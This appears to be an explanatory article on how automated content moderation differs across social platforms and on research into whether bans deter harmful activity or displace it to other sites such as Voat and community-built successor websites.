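# Ecosystem effects of uneven automated content moderation across platforms

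## How automated moderation works and why platforms differ

Content moderation means deciding what people may post on an online platform and acting against posts and accounts that break the rules. Large platforms leave much of it to software because there is far more content than people could read. The eight largest social media platforms in the European Union reported about 630 million moderation actions there in the second half of 2025, or roughly 40 a second (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*).

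Platforms have different written rules, and they put different amounts of effort into enforcing similar ones. The term *uneven moderation* covers both differences. The same people use several platforms and can carry the same video or slogan between them, so it makes sense to consider the platforms together, as an *ecosystem*. When one platform removes a post, the author may give up, upload it to a more permissive platform, or reword it and try again on the original one. Strict moderation on one platform may therefore reduce the total amount of harm or only move it elsewhere, and much of the research on uneven moderation is about which of these happens.

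### Matching and classification

Automated moderation relies on two methods. The first, matching, finds copies of files that someone has already judged harmful. The platform converts a known image or video into a short fingerprint, or hash, and compares the fingerprint of each new upload with its list. Most such systems use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when someone slightly alters the file. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) traces the history of matching. YouTube announced Content ID, which looks for copyrighted material, in 2007. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, for images of child sexual abuse, in 2009. In 2016 several large companies announced a common database of terrorist content, which became the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT). Matching cannot detect a new video or an old threat in new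 words. A match shows only that the file is on the list, so a journalist who posts an extremist clip as evidence triggers the same match as the group that made it.

Classification deals with new content. Engineers train a model on posts that people have labelled as, say, hate speech or not hate speech. The model then gives each new post a score, usually between 0 and 1, that expresses its confidence that the post is hate speech. A platform can also skip the training and instruct a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to assess the post. Either way, the platform has to choose a threshold, the score at which it acts.

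Suppose a hate speech classifier gives a score of 0.72 to a post that insults a religious group. One platform removes anything above 0.6, so it takes the post down. A second platform removes only posts that score above 0.8, so the post stays up, even if the two companies' written rules are identical. A third platform has no hate speech classifier, so the post stays up until a user reports it and a staff member agrees with the report.

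Many systems have more than one threshold. Kayyali describes hate speech classifiers that send a post to a human reviewer at lower confidence and remove it automatically only at very high confidence. On a platform that reviews everything above 0.7, the outcome for the example post would depend on the reviewer and the length of the queue that day.

A higher threshold generally raises precision, the share of removals that were correct, and lowers recall, the share of all violating posts that the system caught. The platform deletes fewer posts by mistake but leaves more harmful ones up. Facebook's reported figures for the second half of 2025 show this pattern, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. About 96 of every 100 removals were correct, but the system missed almost half of the violations. Facebook also reported an accuracy of 1.0000, meaning that practically all its classifications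 were right. Accuracy can be this high despite poor recall because nearly all posts break no rule, so even a system that removed nothing would be right nearly all the time. Kayyali therefore warns that a claim of "99% accurate" means little until the platform explains which measure it is using.

### From a score to an action

When a platform finds a violation, it can attach a label or warning screen, demote the post so that fewer people see it, or cut off the author's advertising income. It can also remove the post. Reddit can quarantine a whole community, which leaves it open but puts a warning in front of it and makes it harder to find (Cerulli, Cima and colleagues, 2026, *The Big Ban Theory*). A ban closes an account or a community. *Deplatforming* is the general term for removing an account, a community or a whole service from the platform or host it depends on. *When Transparency Falls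 Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) classes removals and bans as hard moderation, and warnings and quarantines as soft.

These actions do not all affect engagement in the same direction. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (Tessa, Tardelli et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which posts with warning labels received more engagement than unlabelled posts, though this may well be because platforms labelled posts that were already spreading. Reducing a post's visibility can lower engagement while keeping the post available.

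The same paper gives a formula for matching the action to the offence. Each action has a range of severity within which it is proportionate. The penalty is zero inside that range and, outside it, the square of the distance to the nearer end. If a platform considered a ban proportionate only from 0.9 upward, banning the user who wrote the 0.72 post would carry a penalty of (0.9 − 0.72)², or 0.0324. Removing the post would carry no penalty if removal were proportionate from 0.6. The formula is part of a simulation and does not describe any platform's practice. It does show that two platforms with the same classifier and the same scores can still choose different actions for the same post.

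### Evidence that enforcement differs

The largest body of evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 17 requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, its legal or contractual ground and any use of automation (*Record Sufficiency*, 2026). Online platforms also submit these statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database that the European Commission launched in September 2023.

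*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an analysis of all 353 million records from the eight largest platforms in the database's first 100 days, found substantial differences in their moderation actions and judged X, formerly Twitter, the most inconsistent. Two years later, platforms still differed widely in their use of automation. Trujillo and colleagues found that TikTok recorded 91% of its actions as fully automated, while X recorded nearly all of its as manual. Pinterest reported manual detection followed by a partly automated decision in 99% of cases.

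These figures can't reliably rank platforms by how they actually moderate. X marked its decisions as manual even though it often acted almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their own transparency reports but entered no fully automated decisions in the database, a contradiction that *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) had already identified in earlier data. The database and the platforms' reports also often give different numbers of actions. The table shows both counts, which should be the same, for actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms of service in the second half of 2025, with the database count first.

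| Platform | Actions in EU database (millions) | Actions in own report (millions) | Self-reported precision | Self-reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
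| X | none | 20.87 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube (without advertisements) | 0.17 | 29.95 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |

YouTube probably calculated its recall differently from the other platforms, because the figure, taken literally, would mean that its systems missed almost every violation. *Automated Transparency* (2024) partly blames the database, whose structure leaves platforms a great deal of discretion. The same weakness limited the election study by Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, who examined 1.58 billion actions from the months around the June 2024 European Parliament elections. They found no meaningful change in enforcement, but could not tell whether the platforms had changed nothing or the database had hidden the changes.

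Tests that feed identical text to different systems avoid the reporting problem. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hostile phrase, and most added a call to harm or exclude the group. They ran the sentences through seven systems: the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models, and Perspective, a Google tool that many platforms use. Mean scores ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 with Mistral's service and 0.417 with OpenAI's.

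OpenAI's and Mistral's flagging thresholds do not offset the disagreement between their scores, although suitable thresholds could in principle offset some of it because the scores are not on a common scale. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flags text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. Mistral's threshold is higher, but its scores are so uniformly high that the great majority of the sentences exceed it. OpenAI's scores vary widely, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of 0.747, so at least a quarter of the hateful sentences score below 0.40. The systems also appear to respond to different features of the text. Mistral's service scored friendly sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.03, possibly because Mistral's gives most weight to the group and OpenAI's to the wording.

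The sentences were artificial and all in English, and newer models have since overtaken those tested. A platform can also set its own threshold and add human review. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the choice of supplier alone can change what users may say. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reported a compatible result using existing research datasets, some of which consisted of real comments. Across five commercial services, overall performance scores ranged from 0.59 for Google's Natural Language service to 0.83 for OpenAI's. All five missed hate speech that used coded language and wrongly flagged replies that argued against hate speech.

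Labeling rates also differ between platforms. The news outlet Indicator found corrective notes from users on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. The comparable rate on X was 20.5%.

### Why the rules differ

Platforms differ partly because of money, though the software is cheap. Checking a million posts of 200 characters would cost about $200 with Amazon and $1,000 with Google at the prices Hartmann and colleagues list, and OpenAI's service is free. The expense is in the reviewers, policy staff, and engineers who can adjust a threshold to a particular community and language. A small service that buys a classifier may keep the supplier's settings, and Hartmann and colleagues ask suppliers for better guidance on this. Language coverage is uneven even among the largest platforms. Facebook and Instagram reported the performance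 of their automated systems in all 24 official EU languages, while X did so in seven.

Advertisers dislike appearing beside abuse, but a platform loses attention it could sell when its moderation drives users away. Economists have modelled this trade-off for competing platforms. Moderation also depends heavily on what the service is for. Pinterest and LinkedIn told EU regulators that their users do not come for politics, and both restrict political content, while Facebook, Instagram and YouTube widely allow it.

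Owners' politics can override these considerations. X under Elon Musk has a large audience but relatively little moderation, and Olaizola Rosenblat (2025), in *Whack-a-Mole No More*, cites it as an exception to the usual pattern in which the biggest platforms are the strictest. Her article reviews *Safe Havens for Hate*, a book on extremist groups in which Tamar Mitts argues that regulation helps to produce uneven moderation, because lawmakers concentrate on the largest companies and platforms below the legal threshold become refuges.

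The DSA places its heaviest duties on "very large online platforms", those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their services' risks to society every year and report the accuracy of their automated systems by language. The Act has applied to smaller platforms, with fewer obligations, since February 2024 (*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, 2023). Telegram, the messaging and broadcasting service, is Mitts's main example of a platform close to the 45 million threshold but outside the "very large" category.

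The UK's Online Safety Act covers a wider range of services than the DSA's platform rules. It applies to any site where users can share content or interact with each other, and Olaizola Rosenblat lists online games, dating apps and instant messaging as examples. The DSA's platform rules apply to services that can spread a user's content to an unlimited number of people. A private group chat on a messaging app can therefore fall under the UK law but outside the EU's platform rules. The UK regulator may struggle to enforce the law on so many services.

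Written rules are an imperfect guide to how strictly a platform moderates. Mitts measures strictness by counting the categories of content that a platform's terms prohibit. Olaizola Rosenblat objects that some companies keep elaborate policies and quietly ignore them. Mitts's measure would count such a company as strict.

### The loosening of rules since 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, cut its moderation staff and let many banned accounts return. In January 2025, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ended independent fact-checking in the United States and relaxed its policies on hate speech. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that automated filters would focus on illegal content and severe violations, and that Meta would act on lesser violations only after users reported them. He also said the filters would "require much higher confidence before taking down content".

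That last change raised the threshold, and the results look consistent with that. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) acknowledged that changes meant to reduce mistakes had increased violent and graphic content on Facebook, and said the company had since taken steps against the increase. Meta later reported that the precision of its removals was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Social Media Today remarked that a company will naturally make fewer mistakes if it removes far less, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported a June 2026 finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. A before-and-after count cannot separate the effect of the new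 rules from that of other changes over the same period, and Meta has rejected a similar claim about antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

The loosening reached different countries at different times. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta assured Brazil in January 2025 that fact-checking outside the United States would continue until the company had tested its replacement, Community Notes, in which users write the corrections. In September 2026, Meta began testing the notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries, a step toward replacing professional fact-checkers there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its decisions, had warned in March that the notes were not an adequate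 substitute outside the United States.

Meta is automating more of the enforcement that remains. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026 large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of the company's review requests, and that Meta wanted to reach 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of the year. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, but some employees think the change is too fast. In October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings protest coalition for about 90 minutes during a national day of action. The same month, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two presidential candidates equally after President Lula's campaign complained of restrictions on its posts. Meta blamed system errors in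 both cases.

Some rules have become stricter over the same period. In June, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reported that YouTube had terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views in a campaign against low-quality AI-generated video. Creators who never show their faces complained that the campaign was hurting them too. By late October, YouTube was testing a gentler procedure for certain channels that face termination over spam. The owner has 30 days to fix or remove the offending videos, or can delete the whole library and keep the subscribers (Oberoi, 2026, *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank*).

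## Displacement, deterrence and net harm: what to measure

When a platform bans someone for abuse and the person does not resume it anywhere, the result is *deterrence*. If the person opens an account on a more permissive site and continues the abuse there, the result is *displacement*.

Most bans probably produce both displacement and deterrence. The *displacement ratio* measures the mix by dividing the rise in an activity elsewhere by its fall on the enforcing platform. Suppose a group posts 1,000 abusive messages a month on a large platform and 50 on a small one. After a crackdown, it posts 400 on the large platform and 200 on the small one. The fall is 600 and the rise is 150, so the ratio is 0.25. A ratio of 1 means full replacement. The ratio is negative if the activity also falls elsewhere, which can happen when the small site relied on the large one for recruits.

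*Spillover* is a wider term for any effect of one platform's action on content or behaviour at a platform that took no action. Displaced abuse is one form. Another occurs if long-standing members of the small site, whom no platform has ever acted against, start to copy the newcomers' language.

Criminologists have a similar problem when police concentrate on one neighbourhood, because burglars may move to the next. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which relates the change in crime in a surrounding buffer area to the changes in the policed area and in a control area, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix C* explains. Criminologists can draw the buffer area on a map, but there is no such map for online platforms, and a researcher who looks for displaced users on the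 wrong site will mistake displacement for deterrence.

The word "migration" is also misleading because it suggests that people leave one platform when they join another. *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites* (Wei and Yang, 2025) splits migration into non-use (less use of the old platform) and new use (more use of another). Either can happen without the other, since many people use several platforms at once (*multi-homing*). Suppose 200 people join a fringe platform after a ban, but only 50 of them spend less time on the old one. Someone who counts new accounts will report 200 migrants, even though 150 of them did not cut their use of the old platform. Non-use matters mainly to the enforcing platform, which loses audience and income. New use shows whether the content it removed is reaching an audience elsewhere.

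### From posts to exposure

Even with complete data from every platform, the answer depends on what one counts. A simple accounting identity helps to keep the quantities apart:

exposure to harm = the sum over platforms of (users × posts per user × harmful share × views per post)

The harmful share is the fraction of posts that are harmful, and views per post is the average for those harmful posts. The table applies the identity to a hypothetical ban. A large platform bans a community of 10,000 people, 3,000 of them regroup on a fringe site, and the other 7,000 stop posting.

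| | Before, large platform | After, fringe site | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.30 |
| Posts per user | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |
| Harmful share | 10% | 20% | 2.00 |
| Views per post | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| **Harmful posts** | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 |
| **Harmful views** | 2,000,000 | 360,000 | 0.18 |

Three researchers could measure the effects of this ban correctly and still appear to disagree. One counts harmful posts, finds that they fell by only 10%, and concludes that the ban moved the problem. Another compares the community's language before and after the ban, finds that the harmful share doubled, and concludes that the ban made things worse. The third counts views of harmful posts and finds that they fell by 82%. The displacement ratio is 0.9 for harmful posts and 0.18 for harmful views.

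The share could have doubled without anyone becoming more extreme, because the 3,000 who moved may already have posted more harmful content than the rest. If 20% of their posts were harmful before the ban, the figure for the other 7,000 must have been about 6%, and the community average rises to 20% because those milder members dropped out. To tell whether users changed or the milder ones left, researchers have to follow individual users as well as the community. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, a 2020 study of two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites, tracks both.

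The total also depends on the 7,000 who did not move. If they stay on the large platform and keep posting at the old rate, with 2% of their posts harmful, they add 280,000 harmful views, and the overall fall shrinks from 82% to 68%. The fringe site may also grow. With everything else as in the table, exposure would return to its old level once harmful posts there averaged about 556 views.

Measuring harm by exposure assumes that every view is equally damaging. This is a reasonable approximation for propaganda or false health claims, but a poor one for a group planning an attack, which may need only ten readers.

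### How researchers estimate the effect of a ban

Researchers need to estimate what would have happened without a ban, because counts from before and after it might have differed anyway. Each method of estimating this relies on an assumption.

*Regression discontinuity* compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. If a classifier removes posts scoring above 0.8, for example, users whose posts scored 0.79 and 0.81 are probably much alike, so the removal is the likely reason for any difference in their later behaviour. *Can hate speech be banned online?* (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026) cites a Facebook study of this kind, in which users whose posts scored just above the removal threshold broke the rules less often for a time afterwards. For a ban, the cutoff is usually a date. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cutoff. A related method, *interrupted time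 series*, projects the trend from before the ban and measures how far later figures depart from it. It assumes that the old trend would have continued without the ban.

*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group. If slurs fall from 20 to 8 per 1,000 comments among users of a banned forum, and from 10 to 8 among other users over the same period, the estimated effect of the ban is a fall of 10 per 1,000 (12 minus 2). This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, an assumption called "parallel trends". Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups moved in parallel before the ban. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found that some of their groups had not, so they analysed users separately by how much of their activity had been in banned forums. They also compiled a placebo set of similar forums that Reddit had left open.

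*Account matching* pairs each affected user with an unaffected one who has similar traits, such as account age and number of posts. It assumes that the pairs do not differ in unmeasured ways that affect the outcome, but two people with accounts of the same age can differ greatly in their commitment to a cause. Researchers also use "matching" to mean linking one person's accounts on two platforms, usually by username. That assumes that the same name means the same person, and that people who keep their names behave like those who change them.

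### What happened on the enforcing platforms

In *You Can't Stay Here*, the study that did most to raise the wider question, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) examined two communities that Reddit closed in the summer of 2015. Members of r/fatpeoplehate mocked overweight people, and r/CoonTown was devoted to racist abuse of Black Americans. The researchers took the 25,558 users who had posted in these communities at least five times and matched each to a user of similar forums by account age, total posts and "karma", Reddit's score for how well others receive a user's comments. To measure hate speech, they extracted the words most distinctive of the two communities and manually selected those used mainly as hate speech.

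About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate users stopped posting on Reddit, compared with 10% of their matched counterparts; for r/CoonTown, the figures were 19% and 16%. Users who stayed posted about as much as the comparison group, but their use of the listed words fell relative to that group, by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate users and 81% for r/CoonTown users. Many became more active in other Reddit forums, where the researchers found no significant change in hate speech by newcomers or existing members.

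Chandrasekharan and colleagues concluded the ban worked for Reddit, but thought it had probably not made the internet as a whole less hateful, since Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem". They found 1,536 r/fatpeoplehate usernames on Voat, a Reddit-like site where the group had reassembled.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko also object that the Reddit study included comments from the banned forums in its "before" figures, so part of the fall is automatic. For example, a user might write 50 comments in a hateful forum, with ten slurs, and 50 elsewhere, with one. If Reddit closes the forum and the user carries on elsewhere exactly as before, their rate drops from 11 slurs per 100 comments to 2 per 100, a fall of 82%.

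Their own study avoids this by counting only comments outside the banned forums. It covers June 2020, when Reddit prohibited hateful content and closed about 2,000 forums without suspending their users. Afterwards, users of those forums wrote about 20% fewer slurs in the rest of Reddit. They also became less hateful relative to other people in the same discussions, so a move to politer forums cannot explain the result. They left Reddit no more often than other users did, and the most active members of the banned forums commented more than before. Counting slurs misses coded hostility, and the 2015 and 2020 bans hit different communities. Still, 20% is probably a better guide than 80% or 90% to how much a forum ban changes the way people write elsewhere on the platform.

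The effects of banning prominent people are similarly hard to interpret. Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, studied Twitter's bans on the conspiracy broadcaster Alex Jones, the far-right commentator Milo Yiannopoulos and the comedian Owen Benjamin. Using 49 million tweets from the six months before and after each ban, they estimated that tweets about the three men fell by 92% on average. Some of those tweets had come from opponents calling for the bans, who then had no reason to continue. Compared with similar figures whom Twitter had not banned, the falls were between 64% and 81%.

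The bans had a much smaller effect on the men's supporters. For each man, the median change in a supporter's number of tweets was a fall of between 9% and 19%. Median toxicity, scored from 0 to 1, fell from 0.162 to 0.159 among Jones's supporters and from 0.192 to 0.168 among Yiannopoulos's. Of the 2,935 Jones supporters, 1,234 tweeted significantly less after the ban, but 934 tweeted significantly more. A ban can therefore nearly end conversation about a person while only slightly changing how that person's supporters behave in general.

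Jhaver and colleagues also tracked phrases associated with each man, and one result shows how much an interrupted time series estimate depends on the projected trend. The hashtag #qanon8chan averaged 159 tweets a day before Jones's ban and 58 after it, yet the model's estimate was a 90% increase. The fitted trend was falling so steeply that 58 a day was more than it projected.

### The removals after 6 January 2021

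The largest case is Twitter's removal of about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, tracked a panel of more than 500,000 active users. Misinformation necessarily fell among the removed accounts, but it also fell among the people who had followed them. Many other users who spread misinformation left Twitter voluntarily.

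McCabe and colleagues could not say how large the effect was, because the removals came within days of the January 6th attack. The attack and the news coverage may have made people more cautious, and false claims about the election lost some of their purpose once Congress had certified the result. Data from Twitter also could not rule out displacement. In *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, Miller and Hendrix (2024) report that the researcher Manoel Ribeiro called the study methodologically strong but said that more misinformation on other platforms might have offset the fall on Twitter.

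Researchers can account for the timing by using another platform as a comparison. In *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, Buntain and Snegovaya (2025) paired Twitter users with Reddit users who had behaved similarly before the event and lived through the same news. They judged each account's political leaning from the news sites it linked to. The Twitter users shifted immediately toward more extreme sources, then drifted back toward the centre over the following year. The Reddit users became less extreme at first and showed no change in their long-term trend. This difference makes it less likely that the news alone explains the pattern on Twitter, although Reddit users may have reacted differently to the same news.

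A study of vaccine tweets, *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same removals. It sorted accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. The community around Donald Trump's removed account produced a much smaller share of vaccine tweets than forecast from earlier trends. But from March 2021, the odds that a vaccine tweet came from two neighbouring communities, right-wing influencers and right-wing commentators, were 3.6 and 2.7 times the forecast, respectively. Their tweets also spread further per follower and linked to less reliable sites.

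The two findings are compatible. McCabe and colleagues measured misinformation from removed accounts and their followers, while Broniatowski and colleagues measured each community's share of one topic over almost two years. A community's share can grow because others lose interest, and the vaccine rollout was also changing the topic during that period. Still, the second finding suggests that other accounts can replace removed ones on the same platform, which a study of only the targeted accounts would miss.

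### What the data leave out

Most of this research counts posts, although most of the harm in the accounting identity comes from views. Post counts miss people who read a fringe site every day but never write there. Wei and Yang avoided this problem by using the web browsing records of 12,400 US Twitter users, which capture visits as well as posts. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, likewise used panels that follow the same people across mainstream and fringe sites.

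The lack of data on private channels is a bigger gap. Jhaver and colleagues collected only public tweets, and Broniatowski and colleagues make no claims about direct messages. If a banned community moves to a closed group chat, researchers can no longer see its posts or its readers, so the move looks just like deterrence.

A change of username has the same effect. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that an inactive account does not prove that its owner has left, since the person may have another. If the links are correct, linked accounts therefore give a minimum for the number of people who moved. They may also bias estimates of how those people behave, because someone who keeps a well-known name may be more committed than someone who picks a new name.

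Other events around the time of the bans also affected the Reddit studies. In July 2015, a few weeks after the first ban, moderators closed 2,278 forums to protest the dismissal of a Reddit employee. A comparison group corrects for this only if the protest affected both groups equally. The June 2020 bans came about a month after the murder of George Floyd. Di Lizia and Shevchenko found a rise in commenting after the murder, but it faded within a week, before the bans began.

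### A dataset of 25 interventions

These studies use different time windows, measures and definitions of an affected user, so their results are hard to compare. The Big Ban Theory dataset, which Cerulli and colleagues published in 2026, puts data on 25 interventions from 2015 to 2023 into one format. It holds nearly 39 million messages from about 339,000 Reddit users and covers 15 community bans, six quarantines, two campaigns of post removal, and two bans after which users moved to Voat. Users count as affected if they posted at least ten messages in the moderated community in the three months before the intervention.

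The data cover activity inside and outside the moderated community in the three months before and the three months after each intervention. A banned community has no activity after the ban, so researchers have to compare what its members did elsewhere on Reddit before and after it.

Comments and active users fell after almost every intervention, but by very different amounts. After r/DarkNetMarkets, a forum about illegal online markets, was banned, its former members wrote 86% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit, while former members of the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse wrote about 1% more after its ban. This fits Di Lizia and Shevchenko's finding that left-wing users accounted for the rise in commenting after the 2020 bans.

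The raw falls overstate the effect of moderation. The selection rule includes only users who were active before the intervention, and some of them would have left anyway. The dataset has no comparison groups, and Cerulli and colleagues advise researchers to add their own before drawing causal conclusions.

For the two moves to Voat, the dataset includes only people who kept their Reddit usernames. The 991 matched users of r/fatpeoplehate wrote 111,751 comments in the Reddit community in the three months before the ban and 39,427 in its Voat successor in the three months after, a displacement ratio (later comments divided by earlier ones) of 0.35. For r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, 533 matched users went from 56,780 comments to 16,344, a ratio of 0.29. Both ratios cover only people already known to have moved. The ratio for a whole community could be lower, because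 many members never went to Voat, or higher, because others went there under new names.

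## What banned communities and accounts do next

When Reddit bans a community, its members usually keep their accounts. They can join other Reddit forums, rebuild the community on another site, do both, or give up. People suspended from Twitter have fewer options because they can only return under a new account. Researchers have followed both groups to other sites and disagree most about whether the people who move become more extreme.

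### Two communities that built their own websites

r/The_Donald was a forum for Donald Trump's supporters, notorious for racist posts and conspiracy theories. r/Incels was for "involuntary celibates", men who thought their looks doomed them to rejection by women. Members set up successor websites, thedonald.win and incels.co, and urged the rest to follow. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* compares each community's last 120 days on Reddit with its first 120 days on the new site. For r/Incels, the dividing date is the ban of 7 November 2017. For r/The_Donald, it is 26 February 2020, when Reddit stopped most members from posting, four months before it formally banned the forum.

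The researchers used regression discontinuity, fitting a straight line to the daily figures on each side of the dividing date. They left out the 15 days on each side of that date because the move itself caused a burst of activity. The table shows the gap between the two lines at the dividing date. Active users are those who posted that day, and newcomers are usernames that had never posted in the community before.

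| Daily figure | Just before the move | Change at the move | Change as a share of the earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/The_Donald: posts | 26,650 | −14,416 | −55% |
| r/The_Donald: active users | 7,593 | −4,774 | −65% |
| r/The_Donald: newcomers | 215 | −78 | −30% |
| r/Incels: posts | 4,840 | −2,651 | −73% |
| r/Incels: active users | 960 | −777 | −116% |
| r/Incels: newcomers | 225 | −215 | −150% |

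Two of the falls exceed 100% because r/Incels was growing quickly, so its figures just before the ban were well above their average for the preceding months. Compared with their levels just before the ban, active users fell by 81% and newcomers by 96%.

The study concludes that Reddit's measures greatly reduced activity, but total posts fell only slightly for one community and rose for the other. r/The_Donald had 2.95 million posts in its last 120 days and thedonald.win had 2.67 million in its first 120, a displacement ratio (posts after the move divided by posts before) of 0.90. For r/Incels, the count rose from 358,000 to 411,000, a ratio of 1.15. Posting dropped sharply at the move and then recovered, helped on thedonald.win by a surge after the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. The totals also include the busy days around the move.

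Both communities might have grown if Reddit had not intervened. If their earlier trends had continued, the ratios would be about 0.82 for r/The_Donald and 0.57 for r/Incels, though four months is a long time to extrapolate a linear trend. The number of people posting fell much further than the number of posts, from 80,002 to 38,510 for r/The_Donald and from 18,088 to 2,270 for r/Incels.

After the move, fewer people were posting, but each posted more on average. Daily posts per active user rose by 1.1 on thedonald.win (31% of the earlier average) and by 7.4 on incels.co (123%). Either the move had led people to post more or the casual members had dropped out. To find out which, the researchers traced people who used the same name on Reddit and the new site, 8,651 from r/The_Donald and 286 from r/Incels.

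The members traced to the new sites had already been unusually active on Reddit. Those from r/The_Donald had averaged 127 posts in 120 days, compared with 37 for all members, and those from r/Incels had averaged 320, compared with 20. The 286 traced r/Incels members were under 2% of the people who posted there but had written about a quarter of its posts. After the move, the average traced member posted about 43% less on thedonald.win and 31% less on incels.co. The rise in posts per user therefore came from self-selection, since the most committed members were the most likely to move.

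The researchers also found that the most active quarter of traced members cut their posting by about three-quarters, while the least active quarter at least doubled theirs. They took this as evidence that the move had not "ignited" a dedicated core. But some of that pattern would appear without any move, because people who post unusually often for four months tend to post less in the next four. The average fall in posting across all traced members is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

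### Toxicity after the move

The researchers measured hostility in posts that mentioned each community's favourite targets, such as "leftist" for r/The_Donald and "women" for r/Incels, and counted a post as toxic if Google's Perspective tool scored it above 0.8. On thedonald.win, the toxic share of these posts rose from roughly 2% to 3%. The loss of milder members does not fully explain this, because the toxic share also rose by about 32% among traced members who had written at least one toxic post on each site. On incels.co, the toxic share did not change significantly, either across the community or among its traced members.

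Toxic posts about opponents probably became rarer after the move to thedonald.win, at least at first, even though they made up a higher share of posts. Members' use of the target words fell by 44% at the move, and the number of posts fell by more than half. The researchers did not say whether the drop in activity outweighed the rise in toxicity, since nobody knows how either relates to harm offline.

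A ban largely stops a community's growth, so a platform that acts early leaves fewer people to found a successor. Reddit quarantined r/The_Donald in June 2019 as a first warning, then restricted posting about eight months later. The moderators used that time to build thedonald.win and advertise it at the top of the forum.

### Communities that moved to Voat

Voat was already running when Reddit's banned communities arrived. Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, estimated how many members of r/fatpeoplehate and the QAnon forum r/GreatAwakening moved to Voat. They counted the people who joined the corresponding Voat communities in the six months after each ban, subtracted the number expected from the earlier rate of joining, and assumed that the rest came from Reddit.

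By this estimate, 19% of r/fatpeoplehate's members joined Voat, compared with 73% of members of the QAnon forum r/GreatAwakening. The shares that joined Voat and also left Reddit were 4% and 32%, respectively. Some of the arrivals on Voat may have come from elsewhere or read the Reddit forum without posting, so the r/GreatAwakening figures could be too high, but the gap between the communities is very large.

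Most people whose usernames appear on both Reddit and Voat posted less on Voat than they had on Reddit. The exceptions were QAnon followers who had left Reddit altogether, and they posted almost as often as before. The average share of toxic messages rose from 21% to 30% for r/GreatAwakening and from 29% to 36% for r/fatpeoplehate, and toxicity was still elevated up to two years later. The classifier counts obscene language as toxic even when it isn't aimed at anyone, so some of the measured toxicity may just be swearing.

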